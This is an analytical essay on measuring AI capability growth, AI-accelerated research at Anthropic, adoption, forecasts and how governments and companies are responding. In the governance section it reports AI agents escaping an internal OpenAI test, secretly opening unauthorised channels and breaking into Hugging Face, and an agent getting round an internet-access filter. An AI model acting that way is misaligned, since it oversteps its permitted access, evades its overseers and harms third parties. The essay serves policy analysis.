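*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for the first five models below. The estimate for the last model comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
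|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The time horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every four to five months. From 2019 to early 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

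The newest figures are the least certain. METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few failures to locate its limit. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where a task needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none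 of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One explanation is that developers improve models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good.

### How the tests compare with real work

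Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because a computer can score every task, the model never has to deal with anyone else, and its mistakes rarely have consequences. He also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. These flaws are a good reason not to read "16 hours" as two days of office work, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend, since they applied to the early models as well as the late ones.

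OpenAI and Google have since published figures on their own staff's work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the two companies' figures to work out what agents can do with an 80 per cent success rate.

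| Where the tasks come from | Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 50 per cent | At least 16 hours |
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 80 per cent | 4 hours |
| OpenAI's own research, October 2026 | 46 per cent | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI's own research, adjusted by Naam | 80 per cent | 16 minutes |
| Google's own work | 80 per cent | 9 minutes |

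Part of the gap comes from how people measure the human time. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this, but when he compares OpenAI's 80 per cent figure with what METR's trend would imply for current models, he finds a 33-fold gap.

If the gap stayed at 33 times, a doubling every four months would keep real work only about 20 months behind the tests. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. Yet agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Both can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. METR's method could miss such a change because the curve it fits has too few parameters to capture the top and bottom separately (METR 2026).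 A firm deciding whether to let AI work unsupervised probably cares more about reliability than about gains on long tasks.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR also examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and METR interviewed about 15 staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

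Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many tests. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which amounts to about two years of progress in one. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

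METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current speed-up, though it calls the number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the estimate is right, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted.

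The public evidence for the 80 per cent is thin. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and an individual's gain in productivity is not the same as the company's. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must still have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good as the old, but others at METR disagree.

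There are other reasons to doubt the 1.9 figure as a measure of AI in general:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in everything else.
- Progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later rate look fast.
- Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, as Naam points out. When all developers are counted, the rise disappears from the public record. Epoch AI reported in September 2026, in a data insight on its index, that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points or so a year since September 2024.

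The all-developer figure has a limitation too, because it leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic's progress looks faster partly because METR counted three of its unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest of them, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. If OpenAI and Google also hold back better models, the public record understates their progress too.

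Outsiders can't settle this, since Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors would be glad to hear that it was speeding up. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* it accepts access and computing credits from them. Its staff disagreed on some points.

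It seems more likely than not that work at Anthropic has sped up on tasks that are easy to check. A similar speed-up across the industry, or on harder work, is unproven.

### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in outside inputs, from two effects. Better algorithms change how hard it is to find the next improvement. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find improvements. The paper measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

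a + b × c > 1,

where a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of new improvements, b is their effect on AI's capability, and c is the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements.

With invented values of a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total is 0.8. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms then speeds up further improvements by only 0.8 per cent, so the growth rate falls unless a company keeps adding staff and computers. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates even if the company adds no staff or computers. The acceleration might not last long, because any of the three values can fall again, for example when researchers run short of computers for experiments.

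Cunningham and colleagues translate this into the Epoch index, calculating that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been roughly 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and is rising, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. These gains compound, so if models improve by ten points, research becomes about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent a point and four times as productive at 15 per cent.

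METR's assessment came out seven weeks later and doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR measured how fast the scores rose while Anthropic's staff, spending and computing power were also growing, but the condition concerns what would happen if that growth stopped. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, much of the acceleration would end once those inputs stopped growing so quickly.

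The finding makes 9 per cent look out of date. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from the best internal model as from Claude Mythos 5. If that doubling were real, a gain of eight index points between the models would imply a return of 9 per cent a point, and a gain of five would imply 15 per cent. The public report does not give the number of points, and METR puts little weight on the polls. METR also reports no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in the result.

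The models' poor judgement is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve quickly at narrow optimisation without improving at the other work that research requires. METR learned that AI at Anthropic mostly assists researchers and seldom makes advances alone, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

### How far AI has spread

Surveys of ordinary firms show much slower change. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same US Census question, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) and *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in about five years, much faster than electricity spread. The survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot for its letters the same as one that has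 reorganised its work around AI.

Large firms are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Software developers have adopted AI fastest. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users.

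Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, which was growing about ten times a year, becoming a larger part of the total, while OpenAI was growing three to four times a year. Revenue depends on how much people use AI as well as how many use it, and no economy-wide survey of firms shows anything like eightfold growth, so existing customers are probably buying much more.

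Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) fits the surveys well. They pointed out that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They argue that a firm gains most from a new technology after reorganising its work, and that where errors are dangerous, as in medicine, people sensibly wait until a system has proved reliable. Their later guide to the essay explains that "normal" does not mean trivial, since electricity was a normal technology too. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he wasn't surprised by METR's finding that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed to understand them.

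The revenue figures are the best evidence against the normal-technology view, and McKinsey's flat profit figure is the best evidence for it. The view applies least to AI companies, which own the models, employ people who are used to them and can usually undo a mistake by running the code again. So AI can speed up AI research years before it changes hospitals, and both METR and the normal-technology view could be right.

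### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research in all fields to speed up, not only AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year. The AI figure is so high because the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold each year and the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold. AI does only a small share of the world's research today, so its growth adds little to the total. Once AI matches the human total, which they call parity, it would account for most of the growth in research.

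A rough calculation shows that the result depends little on the figure of 25. If this year's human research effort is one unit and it grows by 4 per cent a year, people will do about 1,260 units in the next century. The table shows how long AI alone would take to do the same amount, assuming it does one unit a year at parity and its output grows from there.

| Yearly growth of AI research effort | Years to match a century of human research |
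|---|---|
| 25 times | 2.6 |
| 5 times | 4.7 |
| 2 times | 9.8 |

Even if AI's research effort only doubled every year, AI would do a century's worth of research in a decade, provided the doubling lasted that long. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the computing power used in the largest training runs to grow perhaps another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stop it, well within ten years. Allowing for this, they expect the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms on training to grow about fivefold a year over the decade, about half as fast as it has been growing.

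The weaker assumptions are that AI will reach parity at all and that more research effort produces proportionally more progress. Parity requires AI that can replace human researchers, including their judgement about what is worth studying. So far, METR's staff have found no use for the tests that AI designed, and OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

Experiments also take time. If a tenth of a field's work is waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, then even infinitely fast thinking can speed up that field at most tenfold. If the share is a quarter, the limit is fourfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress in drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less than in mathematics or computer science. But a century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up on average, so waiting would have to be a small part of research in most fields that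 matter, or AI would have to find ways around it, such as simulation.

New ideas may also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at the same pace. This objection is weaker, because the table already assumes enormous growth in effort. The estimate is a reasonable account of what might follow parity, but it is a much weaker guide to when parity will come. The doubling that METR found at one company, on tasks that computers can check, falls far short of a tenfold speed-up in science.

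### What forecasters expect

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to about 2050, partly because people are predicting different events. At the early end, the writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's assessment to mean that AI could be less than a year from developing its own successors without people, if the trend continues. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that its research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

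On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate in July 2026 for the first general AI system was October 2032. Experts surveyed for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every job that is mainly not physical, assuming it happens this century. That is a much higher bar, and an AI that automates one company's research in 2028 would not meet it. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap, since people who expect automated research in 2028 mostly expect everything else to follow soon after.

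Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15. In March, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). She had since joined METR, whose own team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi.

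Forecasts about real work, by contrast, have been too high. Naam finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, overestimated the tasks AI could do inside AI companies by more than 100 times, though its writers had warned of a gap and have since revised their forecasts. The record supports predictions of fast progress on tests more than predictions of fast effects from that progress.

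### Can power shift before AI spreads?

If power depends on using AI across a whole economy, as Ding argues it did with earlier technologies, political institutions will have years and perhaps decades to respond. A company can't dominate medicine with a system that hospitals haven't bought. But a few people or organizations with strong AI might use it to find flaws in other people's software, plan a political campaign or develop weapons, without needing anyone else to adopt it.

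AI companies have better models than their customers do, and they use them more heavily. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices the company charges outsiders, or about $600,000 over a working year. The top tenth by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Few governments or universities could pay that much for each member of staff.

The advantage a developer gets from a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If time horizons double every four months, a developer six months ahead of the public has a model with a horizon 2.8 times as long as that of the best public model. If they double every two months, the same lead makes the horizon eight times as long. A developer could therefore gain a larger advantage without keeping anything secret for longer.

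Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a lead in capability easily turns into power. Acting on the world also takes money, permission, equipment and other people's cooperation, which a better model doesn't supply. They worry more that governments will respond to the danger by restricting AI to a few trusted companies, which would concentrate power directly. But the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, points out that companies run their AI with vastly more computing power than the public can use, so they can do much more even with the same models.

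The dispute is about how much the holders of strong AI could do without anyone else's help. At present they need a lot of help, because their models mostly assist human researchers and the companies earn money only by selling access. The first of the three unreleased models METR examined finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased when METR published in November. That lead of three or four months amounts to less than one doubling at the recent pace. It would matter much more if the models inside the company could do the next round of research without its staff.

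## How quickly are governments and companies responding to AI?

Anthropic's unreleased models gave it a lead of three or four months in 2026, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass an ordinary law. California took about a year to get from a bill to binding rules for the most capable AI models, and the European Union, which started earlier, took more than five years.

### Europe's 64 months

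The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and set duties for "high-risk" ones, such as systems that sort job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Lawmakers wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The act took over three years to pass and came into force in August 2024. It will be difficult to amend, according to CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by a Brussels think tank. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

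The high-risk rules were the core of the original proposal, and they will apply last. Companies were supposed to comply by August 2026, or by August 2027 for AI built into products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, so the EU took about eight months to postpone the duties, compared with 39 months to create them. A postponement is easier to negotiate than a new law, but the difference also matches the pattern in nineteenth-century Britain, where Parliament acted fastest when influential people wanted something.

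The table converts these delays into doublings of METR's time horizon, using its long-run rate of about one doubling every 196 days.

| Rules | Proposed | In force or enforceable | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 | 10 |
| EU, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 | 12 |
| EU, high-risk products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 88 | 14 |
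| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 2 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3 |

METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about eleven times in the 40 months to early 2026. Ten doublings alone are about a thousandfold increase, for example from half a minute to more than eight hours.

This comparison is rough. The EU took 44 months if the count starts with ChatGPT's release instead of the Commission's proposal. A law also doesn't lose half its value each time the time horizon doubles. For example, a rule that a bank must explain why it refused a loan works equally well whichever model the bank uses. The act's threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models, 10^25 computing operations in training, is more likely to go out of date, though the Commission can change it without a new law.

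The 64 months also aren't an adjustment time, because nobody can yet date AI's first shift in power and the act is not mainly about power. CFG lists defence, labour markets and the concentration of power among the subjects the act doesn't cover.

### American states and a voluntary accord

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei, whose company supported SB 53 and the New York and Illinois bills, says they ask for little more than disclosure because in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous but not how, so detailed rules would probably have missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks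 were plain, and he worried that new policies were at least a year behind the technology.

Disclosure depends on the disclosing company's goodwill. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. They first opened unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI did not notice until mid-July, after Hugging Face had reported the attack, according to *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026).

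On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page agreement that nobody can enforce in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

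The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so companies can choose their own. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. The accord came quickly partly because it is not binding.

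### What Congress had by December

By early December 2026 Congress had several proposals for binding rules, but it had passed none of them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee since July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence for good and halt some advanced models for now | In committee since September |
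| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Set rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Have the National Security Agency review models before release | Introduced on 10 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Require safety frameworks and let officials stop dangerous models in an emergency | Outline only, from 19 November |

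The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of the bipartisan plans. Its sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could pass stricter laws (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They were still asking experts for comments on the text.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill as written might not apply to a repeat of that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

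Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees, and Democrats have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

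### Slowing development

If legislatures can't work much faster, companies could develop AI more slowly. This would lower k, the factor by which AI shortens the time before a shift in power becomes hard to undo.

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what badly controlled agents might do. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the danger. His essay links its central phrase to "Pacing the Frontier", an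 open letter by employees of AI companies.

Amodei's plan calls for companies to admit outside evaluators, then for democratic countries to agree on limits, and finally for an agreement with authoritarian countries. These steps can overlap. Companies can't easily take the second step alone because some agreements between rivals to slow down are legally difficult without government support.

Companies held back some work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, it announced a pause in training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round a filter on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause can't have stopped all such work for long, because OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily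 in October.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes this kind of speed limit among five principles for legislation. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

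A waiting period limits the number of model generations per year, however good AI becomes at building AI. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would bring AI to a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, which supports his view that the offer is hopelessly inadequate. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real gain would be smaller, since a company could keep working with its older models during each wait.

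Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, observes that only Anthropic knew the original November date and that it alone will decide when the delay ends. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which research qualifies. It still released new products in September and November.

A company that slows down alone also loses ground. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

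Trump opposes anything that might hold the AI industry back, because he considers AI critical to global competition and the stock market. He is therefore unlikely to sign a law limiting the pace of AI development. A slowdown would probably also reduce sales at Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use. Senator Elizabeth Warren told a hearing that Huang may keep claiming that the government shouldn't regulate his business in any meaningful way, according to AP.

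China is the more serious obstacle to a pause. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the strongest AI first. thezvi asks whether he would accept a pause that included everyone, which Amodei's essay leaves open. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the agreement does not limit what either country may build.

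A slowdown could concentrate power even if everyone obeyed it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules written for developers with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. Anthropic has held back the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. This protects the public from misuse, but the company's lead grows if it keeps using those models itself. The 14-day rule works the other way, because it limits what the company does with its own models.

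### Speeding up institutions

Legislators can set deadlines, give agencies permanent staff and put inspectors inside companies before anything goes wrong. Lieu's bill would give officials 90 days to write its rules. Kornbluh describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give agencies six months to rank AI hazards, much as health officials rank laboratories that handle dangerous germs. House members have formed an AI safety caucus and want it to act as a rapid-response body after incidents.

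The effect of a deadline depends on what happens if officials miss it. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under Kornbluh's default rules, a missed deadline would count against the company instead.

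Agencies also need enough staff who understand the technology, because a fast procedure would achieve little without them. Amodei's model for AI oversight is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft out of service. Kornbluh says the government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

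Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay before the government learns of a problem. In Amodei's proposal, outsiders work inside a company with almost the same access as employees, like the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks. They might have noticed the channels that OpenAI's agents opened in May. Thezvi reports that evaluators have not yet received all the access that companies promised, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Access alone isn't enough. The Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed in March 2023 but did not make the bank fix them in time.

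People can already sue over harm without waiting for a new agency, but courts are slow. Torreggiani et al. note that juries reached landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube over harm to young people only in 2026, about two decades after the companies were founded.

The usual objection to binding rules is that technology changes too quickly for them. Torreggiani and colleagues cite the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who found that steam-age industrialists said the same, while deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. That is a good answer to people who want no rules at all, but a weaker one to Amodei's worry about bad rules. At Anthropic, he has seen requirements that mattered little take up 95 per cent of the staff's compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't covered.

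A stronger agency also gives more power to whoever controls it. The Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to Kornbluh. A president could therefore punish companies he disliked by having the agency block their models. Emergency powers carry a similar danger. Amodei would limit the power to block models to four risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and add protections against political favouritism. Strong state laws would also help, since a president could not suspend them by replacing one official.

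### Using AI to help public decisions

If AI leaves less time to respond, it might also help officials and citizens use that time better. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to begin now to build and test AI tools for finding facts, negotiating deals and advising decision-makers, so that these are in wide use before progress speeds up. They also want to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.

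Small trials of AI in public deliberation and consultation have been encouraging. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote joint statements for groups of British people who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. In 2025 British officials tried an AI tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that it found much the same themes as human readers.

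Neither trial shows that a legislature would reach a decision sooner, because reading and drafting are only part of the work. Suppose reading and drafting took a quarter of the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. If AI had done both instantly, the act would still have taken about 29 months. The rest of the time went mostly on bargaining between governments and parties, who had to be willing to compromise. AI mediators might help with that, but participants in an experiment, unlike politicians, don't have to answer to voters or donors.

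Governments would also be buying advice from the companies they are trying to regulate. A model could favour its maker's interests in ways that officials did not notice. Even if it did not, officials could become unable to work without it. Another danger is that a ruling party might keep the best tools for itself. As a partial remedy, Amodei suggests that anyone facing a lawsuit or other hostile action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own. The same principle could apply to parliaments, but somebody would have to pay for their AI and check that it matched the government's.

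### Deciding some matters in advance

If people agree on a rule before a crisis, they don't have to negotiate it during one. Agreeing early may also be easier. While nobody knows which company or country will have the strongest AI, each has a reason to accept limits on whoever does, because it may be someone else. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think agreements to share power are feasible only if governments and companies reach them before progress becomes explosive.

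The choices include who may control the strongest AI systems, whom military AI must obey and which uses should be forbidden to all governments. Amodei would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside a country and might give judges an "off switch" for those used abroad. He argues that it is unsafe for either governments or companies to have sole control of the most capable AI.

Earlier attempts to write rules before a technology arrived had mixed results. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred countries from claiming the Moon two and a half years before anyone landed on it, and no country has claimed it since, though none had much to gain from owning it. In 1899 the great powers agreed at The Hague not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and could argue that it had fired no shells. Such loopholes are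 hard to avoid when a rule has to define a technology that doesn't exist yet.

An early definition can also be too wide. The Sanders–Casar bill, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) dates to 23 September, is the only proposal in the table that addresses who may control superintelligence, and it would allow nobody to. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. OpenAI has suggested raising limits on AI's abilities gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. That avoids a permanent definition, but somebody would have to decide each time whether the techniques were good enough.

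The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to make many such decisions. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could refuse permission to develop or release advanced models and order dangerous systems off the internet. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. These powers might well stop a company from gaining too much control, but the president would nominate the department's head and could dismiss them at any time.
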